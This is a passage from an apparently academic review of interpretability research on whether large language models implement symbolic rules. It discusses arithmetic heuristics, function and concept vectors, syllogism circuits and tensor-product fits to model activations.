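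The feature for a 6 and a 9 is also active outside ordinary sums. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model has to predict the year 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for two 9s, the prediction changed to 1998. The same feature responds in tables of costs and of astronomical observations. In (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 support "9" as an answer but also supply 9 to the next step, and the model answers 27. These selected cases are evidence of both content independence and composition. The method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

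### Do enough heuristics make a rule?

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorisation. One could object that a set of heuristics that gives the right answer to every problem is a way of following the rule. For example, the remainders on division by 7, 11 and 13 together identify every number from 0 to 1,000, because 7 × 11 × 13 = 1,001. To calculate 226 − 68, one can subtract the remainders of 68, which are 5, 2 and 3, from those of 226, which are 2, 6 and 5. After adding 7 to the one negative result, this gives 4, 4 and 2, and the only number in the range with those remainders is 158. No single one of these calculations finds the answer, but the three together determine it exactly. That each neuron contributes only a partial result is therefore no argument against rule following.

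Using several mechanisms for the same task is compatible with symbolic processing and can make the result more reliable. Some aircraft, for example, carry several computers that vote on the same calculation. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had to construct conflicts between the retrieval mechanisms, and when the positional mechanism pointed to the same group as one of the other two, the model consistently gave the right answer. Models also reuse binding vectors across tasks and addition features across kinds of text, which supports the view that these parts are general.

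But the remainder method is exact only if every remainder is right. Llama 3 8B's neurons sometimes stay inactive when their pattern is present, and the model gets about 3% of additions and 16% of multiplications wrong. The strength of the votes determines which problems it gets wrong, so a description in terms of numbers and operations cannot predict its errors. The processing is therefore approximate by Smolensky's criterion. The decline in recall with longer lists and the trouble with two statements on one word also suggest approximate processing. They are stronger evidence than the conflicts that researchers created by patching, because they occur in ordinary use.

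A rule also covers cases its user has never seen. The schoolbook method of addition works for numbers of any length because it repeats the same step for each digit. A neuron for results between 150 and 180 does not help with a result of 4,000, so a method built on ranges needs new neurons for larger numbers. Such heuristics can amount to at most a rule for a limited domain. The models studied come close to such a rule for short lists and small sums, but their heuristics do not agree in every case.

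The transformer architecture does not force this outcome. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer only on addition and found that it processed the digits in parallel streams but did badly on one rare type of problem. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes a later addition model whose procedure the researchers fully verified. Llama 3 8B, by contrast, learned from ordinary text and reads each number up to 1,000 as a single token. As Nikankin and colleagues point out, the schoolbook method depends on separating the digits, so a model that reads them one at a time might learn to add differently.

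## Whether a rule is represented the same way across formats and contents

"Cold" is the opposite of "hot" whether a prompt presents the two as an English word pair, as a French pair or as a multiple-choice question. A symbolic program would convert each format into a common form, apply one procedure and convert the result back. If a language model works like this, part of its internal state should depend only on the relation and not on the format, language or subject matter. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, write this requirement as

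f(t(x)) = f(x),

where x is a prompt that expresses the relation, t is any change that preserves the relation, such as translation, and f(x) is the representation in question. A representation that meets the requirement is invariant.

Only the components that supposedly represent the rule itself have to be invariant. Activity in the last layers has to differ between formats, because they must produce "cold" in one and the letter of an option in another. Function vectors are obvious candidates for representing the rule, because adding one can make a model perform a task without any examples.

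### Heads that drive the answer and heads that track the relation

In *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026), the same three researchers tested function vectors on seven relations: antonym, synonym, category, cause and effect, translation, past tense and plural. Each relation appeared as English word pairs, as pairs in French or Spanish, and as English multiple-choice questions. They gave 1,050 prompts, 50 per combination, to two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen 2.5 models.

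They ranked all the attention heads in two ways. The first ranking was causal and used the function-vector score, which measures how far a head's normal output restores the right answer to a prompt with spoiled examples, such as "house → cold" in place of "hot → cold". The second used representational similarity analysis to measure how well a head's outputs grouped the prompts by relation, regardless of format. They added up the outputs of the top heads in the first ranking to get a function vector, and those of the top heads in the second to get what they call a concept vector.

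The function vectors grouped mainly by question format (word pairs or multiple choice), not by language (English or French). In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90. Vectors for the same relation had a similarity close to 0 when they came from different formats.

The vectors still grouped by format when the model had to write out the chosen word instead of answering with a letter, so the letter answers do not explain the grouping. The use of different heads does not explain it either, because three heads were among the ten most important in all three formats, and their outputs for the same relation were also nearly orthogonal across the two types of question.

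Concept vectors grouped mainly by relation, though format still had some effect. The grouping is partly a result of the method, since Opiełka and colleagues chose the heads for that property. The small number of heads shared by the two rankings is more informative. The last column below gives the overlap expected if the rankings were unrelated, calculated from the number of heads in each model.

| Model | Shared heads in top 20 | Shared heads in top 100 | Expected by chance in top 100 |
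|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 28 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 | 39 | 13 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 1 | 13 | 2 |

Llama 3.1 70B has 5,120 attention heads, so two random sets of 20 would usually share none either. The lack of overlap therefore shows that the most influential heads are not the ones that track the relation most consistently, but not that the two properties exclude each other. In the top 100, every model has more shared heads than expected by chance.

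### Steering with each kind of vector

To test how the vectors affect output, Opiełka and colleagues wrote prompts that mixed three examples of one relation with two translations from English into French and ended with a new word. The models tended to translate that word. The researchers then added a vector for the relation in the three examples to the residual stream at the last position. In one antonym prompt, the new word was "salty". Without the vector, Llama 3.1 70B gave the beginning of the French translation a probability of 49% and "sweet" 2%. The table shows which tokens' probabilities rose most, in percentage points.

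| Prompts that supplied the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English word pairs | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| French word pairs | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

"Su" and "dou" are the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", French words for sweet, and the answers to the multiple-choice questions began with the bracket. So the function vectors carried the format as well as the relation. More generally, function vectors had the largest effects when they came from English word pairs, like those in the mixed prompts, while concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects. Antonyms are a favourable case, though, because Opiełka and colleagues used antonym prompts to choose the strength of the vectors.

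In another test, the prompts mixed Spanish antonyms with Spanish-to-English translations. Concept vectors from English antonym prompts made the Spanish antonym more likely, such as "muerto" (dead) for "vivo" (alive). It seems that the vectors strengthened the antonym relation and the prompt determined the language, which is what we would expect if the vectors referred to a general rule.

However, concept vectors, the representations that look most like abstract rules, could strengthen a task only if the prompt already contained it. In the 2025 study, adding a function vector to prompts without examples gave Llama 3.1 70B 58% accuracy, while adding a concept vector gave 2%.

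Patching between prompts of the same format might have favoured format-specific heads, so Opiełka and colleagues also patched across formats in Llama 3.1 70B. The five most influential heads always included between one and four of the original top five function-vector heads, and never any of the top five concept-vector heads. For patches into multiple-choice prompts, the ranking of the heads may be mostly noise, because even the best head raised the probability of the right answer by only 1 or 2 percentage points.

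Opiełka and colleagues suggest two explanations for the division. The concept-vector heads may detect the task and pass this information to the function-vector heads, which carry out the task, or they may belong to a backup circuit that the answer does not normally depend on. Patching one head at a time cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it would miss heads that have an effect only in combination.

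### Nearly orthogonal vectors with a shared part

The cross-format experiment also produced a result that does not fit easily with the view that function vectors are specific to a format. Patching a single head from multiple-choice prompts into English word-pair prompts raised the probability of the right answer by up to 23 percentage points. The function vectors for the two formats were nearly orthogonal, but the heads that produce them still carried information the model could use in the other format.

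A small calculation shows how this is possible. Suppose that each function vector is the sum of a format part of length 3 and a relation part of length 1, and that all the parts are at right angles to each other. Two vectors with the same format but different relations then have a cosine similarity of

(3 × 3) / (3² + 1²) = 0.90,

while two with the same relation but different formats have a similarity of

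(1 × 1) / (3² + 1²) = 0.10.

This is close to the measured pattern, although the relation part is exactly the same in both formats. A later component that responded only to the relation part would treat the formats alike. A large format part can hide a shared linear representation of the relation from cosine similarity, although Opiełka and colleagues argue that cosine similarity would reveal one. Subtracting each format's average vector before the comparison would be a better test. The calculation shows only that near-orthogonality cannot rule out an invariant part in real function vectors, not that they have one.

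Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, found independent evidence that cosine similarity is a poor guide to what a vector does. Nadaf computed vectors for 12 tasks from eight wordings of each, such as "The opposite of hot is" and "antonym(hot) =", and tested every vector on the other wordings. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on antonyms averaged 74% whether or not the wordings matched. The largest drop when they differed was in English-to-Spanish translation, from 83% to 66%. Across six models, after Nadaf accounted for the task, the similarity between two vectors explained at most another 1.1% of the variation in how well one worked in place of the other.

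However, Nadaf's experiment is an easier test of invariance. It included no multiple-choice questions, and every prompt contained a keyword for the task, such as "antonym". Nadaf computed each vector by subtracting the average state for prompts without examples from the average state for prompts with them. Since both kinds of prompt named the relation, the vector may have mainly encoded the expected form of the answer.

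The evidence for shared components is stronger for arithmetic. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) identifies the neurons that matter most when three Llama models solve the same problem as an equation, a word problem or Python code. A small set of neurons mattered in all three formats. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying the activity of these neurons from the successful run corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction.

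The later layers must therefore use these neurons in much the same way whatever the format. But the copied activity may have contained the answer itself, because the successful run had already processed the same numbers and the neurons were in the second half of the model, where a probe can read off the answer. The experiment is good evidence that the formats share a representation of results, but weaker evidence that they share the whole procedure for finding them.

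### "Previous" and "next"

Even concept vectors do not cover every relation. Opiełka and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that represent "previous" and "next" consistently. Some prompts used familiar lists, such as the days of the week, and in others the answer was the letter or word just before or after an asterisk. No head scored above 0.16 on the similarity measure for "previous" and "next", while heads that tracked verbal relations such as antonyms scored up to 0.75. Llama 3.1 70B still solved 98% of the list problems and 62% of the asterisk problems.

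Opiełka and colleagues then gave the model letter-string puzzles in altered alphabets, with one example each. Accuracy was 35% with the ordinary alphabet, 10% with two letters out of place, 5% with five, and 0% with ten or twenty. Each kind of task had its own cluster of vectors, and there was no sign of a shared representation of "next". They link this lack of a shared representation to the model's failure to generalise.

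The letter strings are weak evidence for that explanation, though it is plausible. The model failed most of the puzzles even in the ordinary alphabet, although Yang and colleagues found it almost perfect on successors after two examples. If it often failed to recognise the task, we would not expect it to represent "next" clearly. The relation may also differ between tasks, since the model recalls the day after Monday from memory but has to find the letter after an asterisk in the prompt. Opiełka and colleagues add that their method could have missed a nonlinear representation.

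More recently, *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (Shan, 2026) did find something in Qwen2.5-7B that carries over between the integers from 0 to 15 and the letters from a to p. For an integer such as 3, Shan recorded the model's state when the task was to give the previous number and subtracted its state when the task was to give the next one. Shan then added the difference to the model's state just before it named the letter after "i". If the difference represents the change from "next" to "previous", the answer should move from "j" towards "h".

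The vector transferred from integers to letters, and it had a stronger effect than random vectors of the same length or differences between the wrong operations. Transfer from letters to integers worked too. Because Shan matched each integer to a letter five places further along, the vector could not have worked just by carrying over the integer's answer. Subtracting one state from another for the same integer removes much of what they have in common, including the format. This might explain why Shan found a shared part where comparisons of whole vectors had not.

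But this was the only success among 36 planned combinations of wording, symbols and operations. Many of the others never reached the causal test, because the model was not accurate enough on the tasks. Only six qualified for the test in the final round. Three of them passed, but two of those had not passed in the previous round. Shan therefore does not claim a general representation of "next" and "previous".

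### Validity and plausibility

A rule of logic should also give the same result whatever the argument is about. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, from October 2025, tested whether models represent an argument's validity separately from the truth of its conclusion. The models judged the validity of 1,280 syllogisms, half with true conclusions such as "some dogs are canines" and half with false ones such as "some dogs are cats". In a separate task, they judged whether each conclusion was true.

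Without written reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B showed a strong content effect:

| | True conclusion | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 100% correct | 61% correct |
| Invalid argument | 68% correct | 98% correct |

The researchers computed a direction for validity in the residual stream by taking the model's average state for arguments it called valid and subtracting its average state for those it called invalid. They computed a direction for plausibility in the same way from its judgements of true and false. These two directions are fairly similar. The similarity between validity and two control concepts was only between −0.17 and 0.13, so validity and plausibility are not similar merely because both directions come from yes-or-no judgements.

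If the plausibility and validity directions have a similarity of 0.6, moving one unit along the plausibility direction also moves 0.6 units along the validity direction. A believable conclusion could therefore make an argument look more valid to the model. Consistent with this, adding or subtracting the plausibility vector in certain late layers often reversed the models' judgements of validity, and the validity vector likewise reversed judgements of truth. The content effect was about 6 percentage points larger for each 0.1 increase in similarity.

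The content effect could have caused part of the similarity, rather than the reverse, because the researchers grouped the arguments by the model's own answers. The accuracies above imply that about 69% of the arguments Qwen2.5-32B called valid had true conclusions, compared with 35% of those it called invalid. The validity vector, which is the difference between the two groups' averages, would therefore include some plausibility even if the model represented validity and plausibility separately. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the similarity persisted when written reasoning removed most of the content effect.

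The corrective vector that removed most of the content effect in Qwen2.5-32B differed from both of these. The researchers took the model's average state when judging validity, subtracted its average state when judging truth, multiplied the result by 1.5 and added it at layer 43. In Qwen3-14B, the same method reduced the effect from 21 points to 4. Every syllogism received the same vector, so it could not have supplied the right answers. It more likely strengthened the model's representation of which task it was doing. This suggests that the model had information about validity that it was not fully using.

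### A syllogism circuit that works best on letters

A language model may have a circuit that processes the form of an argument regardless of its content. In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) looked for one in GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019. They gave it prompts such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" and tested whether it assigned a higher probability to C than to B as the next word.

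Kim and colleagues found that some early heads favour B, because the last words repeat the beginning of the first premise. Other heads detect that B occurs in both premises, and a head in the middle of the model uses this information to suppress B. Later heads copy C to the end. When they ablated all the other heads, the remaining circuit performed as well as the full model, and ablating the circuit impaired performance. Both results held when they replaced the letters with numbers or wrote "each" instead of "all".

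With real words, the model still needed the circuit, so part of the mechanism is independent of content. The circuit was also largely sufficient when the premises were true, but not when they were false, as in "All pilots are people. All people are blond." To test whether content was interfering, Kim and colleagues replaced the subject ("pilots"), which should not affect the choice between "people" and "blond". The replacement lowered the preference for the right answer by 0.66 points on average with words and 0.00 with letters. The researchers attribute the difference to additional heads that carry world knowledge. However, the effect varied widely between examples, with a standard deviation of 1.27.

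The content-independent part may not be a rule of inference. A circuit that suppresses the repeated term would also complete "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are" with C, which does not follow. Kim and colleagues tested only valid forms, so a model could succeed on their task either by deduction or by picking the leftover term. The model's accuracy was below 60% on 11 of the 15 valid forms, including one at 4%. They conclude that the mechanism can transfer to other content but is not an abstract logical principle. They found similar patterns in models with up to about 1.5 billion weights, though the Qwen models suppressed the repeated term at a different position.

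Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to make larger models process syllogisms in words as they process syllogisms in letters. They trained small networks to turn the activations for a syllogism about things such as flowers and water into those for a version with letters, and blended the result into the model's own activations. Their score, which combines accuracy with a penalty for belief bias, rose from 58 to 97 out of 100 in English, averaged over six models. The networks were trained only on English, but they also raised the score from 48 to 86 in six other widely used languages, including French and Chinese, and from 52 to 68 in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu.

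The transfer suggests that the models encode something about the form of an argument similarly across languages, though least similarly in languages with less training text. But the added networks may have done some of the reasoning. Training moved each argument towards letter versions with the same validity and away from those with the opposite validity, so the networks could have learned to tell valid arguments from invalid ones themselves. The data contained only 24 logical forms, which would have made this easier.

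### What follows for the ABA mechanism

These results are relevant to the symbolic induction heads that Yang and colleagues found in the middle stage of the ABA mechanism, because they are largely the same heads that produce function vectors. If they behave in the ABA task as they do for antonyms, their output might represent "A, in lines separated by carets" rather than just "A". The model would then have a different variable for each format, which would be approximate symbolic processing.

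Opiełka and colleagues apply Yang and colleagues' two criteria for symbolic processing, which are independence from content and the use of pointers. They argue that concept vectors meet both criteria, whereas function vectors store content directly. If they are right, the heads in the middle stage are the wrong ones for a symbolic mechanism.

The argument is suggestive but not conclusive, because the tasks differ too much. A model needs knowledge stored in its weights to find an antonym, whereas the prompt contains all the information it needs to complete an ABA pattern. The heads may also differ, since Yang and colleagues identified them with ABA and ABB prompts, while Opiełka and colleagues averaged over seven relations between words. Yang and colleagues' own scores for synonyms and antonyms show that heads that matter for one relation need not matter for another.

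The two studies also varied different things. Yang and colleagues' probe identified the role almost perfectly with new words in the same layout. Opiełka and colleagues found that function vectors change with the type of question. That finding is compatible with a role that stays the same for any words within one layout. Even across layouts, the vectors might share a small part that identifies the role, as in the calculation above. Researchers could test this by presenting the ABA patterns as sentences or multiple-choice questions and patching the middle heads between these formats.

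## Replacing a model's internal vectors with a symbolic formula

Researchers use patching and probing to look for single pieces of a symbolic mechanism, such as a head that carries a role or a direction that marks validity. McCoy and colleagues tested a broader claim with a method they call DISCOVER, which replaces a model's entire internal vector with the output of a formula that uses only fillers and roles. If the model still answers correctly, the formula has captured everything in the vector that the answer depends on. *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018) had introduced the method on small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time.

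### Fitting the formula

The formula is a tensor product representation with one addition:

E = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b.

W and b resize, rotate and shift the sum in brackets to match the model's own vectors. McCoy and colleagues' first example is a small network that reverses lists of letters, turning "Q M Z" into "Z M Q". Its first half, the encoder, compresses the list into one vector, and its second half, the decoder, writes the output from that vector. The method has four steps:

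1. The researchers choose the fillers and roles. Here the fillers are the letters and the roles are their positions.
2. They run the network on 50,000 lists and record the encoder's vector for each.
3. They adjust the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the formula's output is as close as possible to the recorded vectors. This step ignores the network's answers.
4. On new lists, they give the decoder the formula's vector instead of the encoder's and count how often the whole output is right.

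The result depends on the choice of roles. When McCoy and colleagues counted each letter's position from both ends of the list, the decoder was right at least 99.98% of the time in all ten networks they trained. Counting only from the left gave poor results, because "Q in first position" adds the same vector to "Q M Z" as to "Q S", although the decoder has to write Q third for the first list and second for the other. Counting only from the right worked nearly as well as counting from both ends, because a letter's distance from the end of the list is its place in the reversed output.

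The failure with left-to-right roles shows that the formula can't fit every set of vectors, which makes its successes more informative. Extra parameters don't explain the successes, because a scheme that identified each position by its neighbouring letters did worse with 729 roles than counting from both ends did with 21. Giving every letter the same role also failed, except in networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where input order doesn't matter. Counting from both ends worked for reversing, copying and interleaving lists in four types of network, including transformers, with an average accuracy of at least 97.3% in every combination of task and network.

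### Seven language models

A language model spreads a sentence over many vectors, so McCoy and colleagues chose a single vector that might represent all of it, the one at the full stop. They trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the sentence from this vector, then gave the decoder the vector produced by the formula instead. The seven models ranged from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Gemma 3 27B and GPT-OSS-20b (both 2025).

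When the roles were subject, verb and object, the decoder perfectly reconstructed sentences such as "The spy helped the poet" from the formula's vectors. For lists of three to five nouns, roles that counted positions from both ends worked about as well as the models' own vectors. Using the preceding word as the role worked much worse, although it provided 301 roles instead of 12 and enough information to rebuild every list. Counting from both ends also worked better than grammatical roles on more complex sentences, even when the decoder had to produce a grammatical analysis. At the full stop, these models seem to store mainly word order.

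This experiment does not show that the language models themselves use the structure, because the decoder was new. It also does not show that a model with such vectors can reason abstractly. The formula worked for GPT-2 XL, even though the GPT-2 models did badly on Yang and colleagues' ABA patterns. A model can store which word is in which position without being able to infer a rule from examples.

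### Six tasks in GPT-OSS

McCoy and colleagues tested whether a language model uses this structure by replacing GPT-OSS's vectors while it solved problems. The examples here are simplified.

| Task | Problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 7 + −6 × 3 | −11 |
| Syllogisms | No polite agents are painters. All gamblers are painters. | No gamblers are polite agents. |
| Running code | Apply a function that puts Q at the front to the list S, M, V | Q, S, M, V |
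| Active to passive | The spy helped the poet. | The poet was helped by the spy. |
| Past to present | The spy helped the poet. | The spy helps the poet. |
| Statement to question | The professor would visit the musician. | Would the professor visit the musician? |

They replaced every vector for the problem itself, at all 25 layers, but not the vectors for the instructions and worked examples. The most successful roles were based on the assumption that each token's vector encodes that token and all the earlier ones in the problem. Each role therefore names two positions, the encoded token's and the vector's. For example, in the vector at "poet", "spy" has the role "subject noun, as encoded at the object noun".

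With these roles, GPT-OSS's accuracy was at most 2.36 percentage points below normal, with the largest loss in arithmetic. Roles based on the assumption that each vector encodes only its own token gave lower accuracy on all six tasks, so the vectors probably combine information about several tokens.

In the arithmetic task, as long as the signs and operators stay the same, changing the first number from 3 to 8 changes the formula's vectors by a fixed amount, whatever the second number is. But if the two numbers are multiplied, the same change raises the product by five times the second number, so no linear readout of the formula's vectors could give the product. GPT-OSS still answers correctly, so it must be able to work out the product from the separate numbers once it starts writing the answer.

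### Moving an adjective

Replacing whole vectors doesn't show whether the model treats their parts separately. McCoy and colleagues tested this by editing single parts, a technique from *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (2019). Suppose GPT-OSS has to put "The economists stopped the polite tourists" into the present tense. To move "polite" from the object to the subject, the experimenter changes the model's own vectors as follows:

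new vector = old vector − W(f ⊗ r₁) + W(f ⊗ r₂),

where f stands for "polite", r₁ for "object adjective" and r₂ for "subject adjective". The text of the prompt stays the same. If the edit works, GPT-OSS writes "The polite economists stop the tourists" instead of "The economists stop the polite tourists". Edits of this type succeeded 98.0% of the time.

Each vector is supposed to encode all earlier tokens, so changing one word means editing the vectors at many positions. To change "spy" to "astronaut" in "The spy helped the poet", the vectors at "spy", every later word and the full stop have to be edited in every layer. Editing only the vectors at the word itself worked almost as well for changing a word but much less well for moving one. GPT-OSS seems to store a word's identity mainly at the word itself and to spread information about structure over several positions.

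McCoy and colleagues tried 31 kinds of edit, with 100 trials of each, and the average success rate was 90.3%. Changing 3 to 8 in −2 + 3 × −4 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits like this succeeded 97.8% of the time. Moving a letter from one list to another in a piece of code succeeded 95.0% of the time, and moving a prepositional phrase succeeded 89.2% of the time.

An edit might move a word to a certain place in the sequence without regard to grammar. To check this, McCoy and colleagues compared two changes:

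- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian".
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian".

Both changes move "popular" from fifth to eighth place, but between different grammatical positions. If only the place in the sequence mattered, the edit for one sentence would also work on the other. In the present-tense task, the matching edit always worked for these sentences and the wrong edit never did. With relative clauses, such as "the miner who the professor stops", the wrong edit worked up to 61% of the time. The roles in GPT-OSS therefore reflect grammar, but either the roles or the formula does not always fully separate grammar from word order.

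### Pairs missing from the formula's data

A formula can fit well even if the model does not combine roles and fillers. With enough dimensions, it can store an unrelated vector for every pair, so that the vector for "scientist as subject" has nothing in common with the one for "scientist as object". The formula is then a lookup table written as a tensor product, and edits based on it would still work.

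McCoy and colleagues therefore fitted the formula again without certain pairs. "Scientist", for example, might appear in every role except subject. The formula can predict the missing vector only if the model encodes "scientist" and "subject" consistently across pairs. They confirmed this with two copying networks whose encodings they had designed. One used tensor products and the other used a random vector for each pair. The formula fitted both networks well on familiar pairs, but it predicted the vectors for the missing pairs only in the tensor-product network.

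They compared the results with those of a solver that puts the familiar items in the right places and shuffles the rest. With n missing pairs, this solver is right once in n! attempts, or one in six when n is 3. The formula did much better than the solver for the full-stop vectors of all seven language models, apart from some results at the first layer, and for every GPT-OSS task except arithmetic. In the runs they used to tune the method, with two missing pairs, accuracy was 94% on syllogisms, 100% on the code and grammar tasks, and 43% on arithmetic. Shuffling would give 50%, or more on arithmetic, where swapping two numbers that are multiplied doesn't change the product.

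The arithmetic exception fits Nikankin and colleagues' evidence that language models calculate with many partial heuristics. For example, a model that relies on neurons that respond to an even first number has little need to encode 3 the same way in the first and third positions. Yet edits to numbers almost always succeeded, which confirms that successful edits alone are not evidence of free combination.

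But the exception could also have a less interesting cause. McCoy and colleagues withheld a third of the non-zero digits from each position (1, 2 and 3 from the first, 4, 5 and 6 from the second, and 7, 8 and 9 from the third). A small error in a predicted vector may also be enough to turn one number into another, while a similar error might still leave "scientist" recognisable. The results also depend on the fitting procedure. In the full-stop vectors of three models, accuracy with five missing pairs was 0% until the researchers added a penalty for using unnecessary dimensions, which raised it to between 86% and 90%. The successes are therefore stronger evidence than the failure, because the fitting procedure can miss a regularity that exists, but the formula can't predict missing pairs unless the vectors have some regularity.

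### Is the model approximate, or only the formula?

McCoy and colleagues conclude that neural networks contain symbolic structure but implement it only approximately, which is close to Smolensky's position from 1988. Their first main reason is that about one edit in ten fails, whereas a true symbol system would carry out every edit. The second is that the decoder for complex sentences, which was trained on the model's vectors, worked better on the formula's. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS, it reconstructed 71% of sentences from the model's vectors and 96% from the formula's. They interpret this as a sign that the decoder learned to rely on a structure that the formula reproduces without the model's noise.

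The failed edits are weak evidence, because the model also makes mistakes without edits. GPT-OSS solved 76% of the syllogisms, 94% of the passive sentences and more than 96% of the problems in each of the other four tasks, so its average across the six tasks was between 92% and 95%. If the edits were spread evenly over the tasks and included problems the model would have got wrong anyway, such mistakes would account for at least half of the failures.

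The remaining failures could come from errors in the formula. But if its vectors for individual pairs were poor, replacing all of GPT-OSS's vectors should also have caused many failures. Doing so lowered the score by at most 2.36 points. Unlike a full replacement, an edit keeps the part of the model's vector that the formula does not describe, and this part still reflects the original sentence. If it causes some of the failures, the model's behaviour depends on more than fillers and roles, as McCoy and colleagues believe. A direct comparison would need the same problems for both tests.

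The decoder's better performance on the formula's vectors is explained more simply by the formula's input than by noisy structure. The formula receives the correct words and positions, so it restores an adjective that the model's vector has lost by the full stop. The gap therefore shows that some information is missing or hard to read at that position, but not that GPT-OSS handles structure inexactly. GPT-OSS can still use the earlier words, which the decoder can't access. The gap is also smaller per word, because one wrong word makes the whole sentence count as wrong. If a sentence has eight variable words and errors are independent, whole-sentence accuracies of 71% and 96% correspond to about 96% and 99.5% per word. The result is still good evidence that the decoder relies on the type of structure in the formula, because the decoder had never trained on the formula's vectors.

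Zhang and McCoy (2026) provide more direct evidence in a companion paper, *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*. They fitted the same kind of formula to models' vectors for sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef". It explained over 90% of the variation in vectors from models designed to represent whole sentences, compared with over 60% for three ordinary language models. They suggest the fit was worse for ordinary models because training had not optimised their vector at the full stop to summarise the sentence.

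If the formula fits as well as it can, the part of the vector it leaves unexplained must depend on how the subject, verb and object combine. The sentences differ only in those three words, and a language model computes the same vector each time it reads the same sentence, so the unexplained part can't be random noise. "Chef" would then contribute something slightly different when the actor sees the chef than when someone else does. Smolensky expected this when he argued that coffee in a cup and coffee in a can have different representations.

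Even so, this dependence on context may not affect the model's answers. The vector might contain an exact record of the three words as well as information about what the sentence implies or what is likely to follow. In Zhang and McCoy's small networks for copying and reversing lists, the formula explained about 94% of the variation in the vectors, but replacing the vectors with the formula's output preserved 99.97% of the answers, so the variation it missed had almost no effect on those tasks.

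They also ran a test on the small networks that doesn't depend on a fitted formula. If every position contributes separately, the networks' own vectors should satisfy

⟨2 1 7⟩ − ⟨3 1 0⟩ + ⟨3 5 0⟩ ≈ ⟨2 5 7⟩,

because the first two vectors differ from the last two only in having 1 instead of 5 in the middle. For 99.2% of such combinations, the closest vector among the candidates was the right one. The additive structure therefore belongs to the networks and is not a product of the fitting, although a test that asks only for the closest vector can't show that the structure is exact.

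Accuracy alone is also weak evidence that the formula meets Smolensky's criterion, which requires a symbolic description to predict mistakes too. McCoy and colleagues measured how often GPT-OSS answered correctly with the formula's vectors. The model normally gets nearly a quarter of syllogisms wrong, so it could keep the same score with those vectors while making different mistakes. The formula would meet the criterion only if the model gave the same wrong answers with the formula's vectors as with its own.

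### What the researchers supply

The researchers defined the roles and wrote a separate procedure for each of the six tasks to assign them. For the code problems, one role is "second element of the list y". GPT-OSS has to infer from the text which list belongs to which name, but the formula is given this information. An earlier version of the method can learn roles itself in small networks. McCoy and colleagues did not use it because they wanted to study how a model represents structure when they already knew which structure to expect.

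The formula may also contain more structure than the model does. For example, a formula whose roles give positions from both ends can fit a model that tracks positions only from the left, because half of each role can go unused. McCoy and colleagues used the same roles at every layer of GPT-OSS, although different layers probably encode different things. A good fit supports the broader claim that the vectors are sums of bound pairs of roles and fillers, but it doesn't show that the model uses tensor products in particular, because the other main proposals for storing symbols in vectors are special cases of the same formula.

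The inputs were also much more regular than ordinary text. The arithmetic problems had only two forms, with numbers from −9 to 9, and the sentences followed fixed grammars with short word lists. An ordinary program could solve all six tasks perfectly. McCoy and colleagues point out that most uses of language also require statistical judgements that no known symbolic program handles well, and the formula has not yet been tested on such uses.

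The formula describes a model's vectors, not the computation that produces or uses them. McCoy and colleagues compare their work to describing a finished feather without explaining how feathers grow. They don't claim that a transformer ever multiplies filler vectors by role vectors. A model could represent a problem exactly and still use an inexact procedure to solve it, as may happen in arithmetic.

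### Compositional vectors without compositional behaviour

Networks often fail to handle new combinations of familiar parts, which they should be able to do if they build their vectors from reusable parts. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and Linzen (2020) in which networks learned to translate English sentences into descriptions of their meaning. Networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. This is a failure of systematicity, which Fodor and Pylyshyn thought only a symbol system could guarantee.

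The success with missing pairs doesn't contradict this, because McCoy and colleagues withheld those pairs only from the formula. The language models' training text presumably included many sentences with scientists as subjects. The test shows that a model's vectors for familiar combinations follow a common pattern, but not that the model would extend the pattern to a combination absent from its training text.

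McCoy and colleagues suggest that a large network might form compositional vectors only for combinations it meets in training. They illustrate this with word2vec, an older, smaller system that gives every word its own vector. In the best-known results, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" comes out close to "queen". But the system is only a table, and training adjusts each entry separately. If "queen" had been missing from the training text, nothing would have moved its vector to the right place.

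A network can also fail on a new combination that its input represents correctly. Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, trained networks to draw a blurred dot at a given position in an image. Separate units supplied the horizontal and vertical coordinates, so the networks didn't have to learn to tell them apart. The training images included every value of each coordinate but no dots in the central region. When asked for a dot there, the networks drew several dots, apparently by blending training images that shared one coordinate with the requested dot. The coordinates became increasingly mixed deeper in the network. Networks generalised well when changes to the architecture or specially chosen training images made them draw the two coordinates separately in the image.

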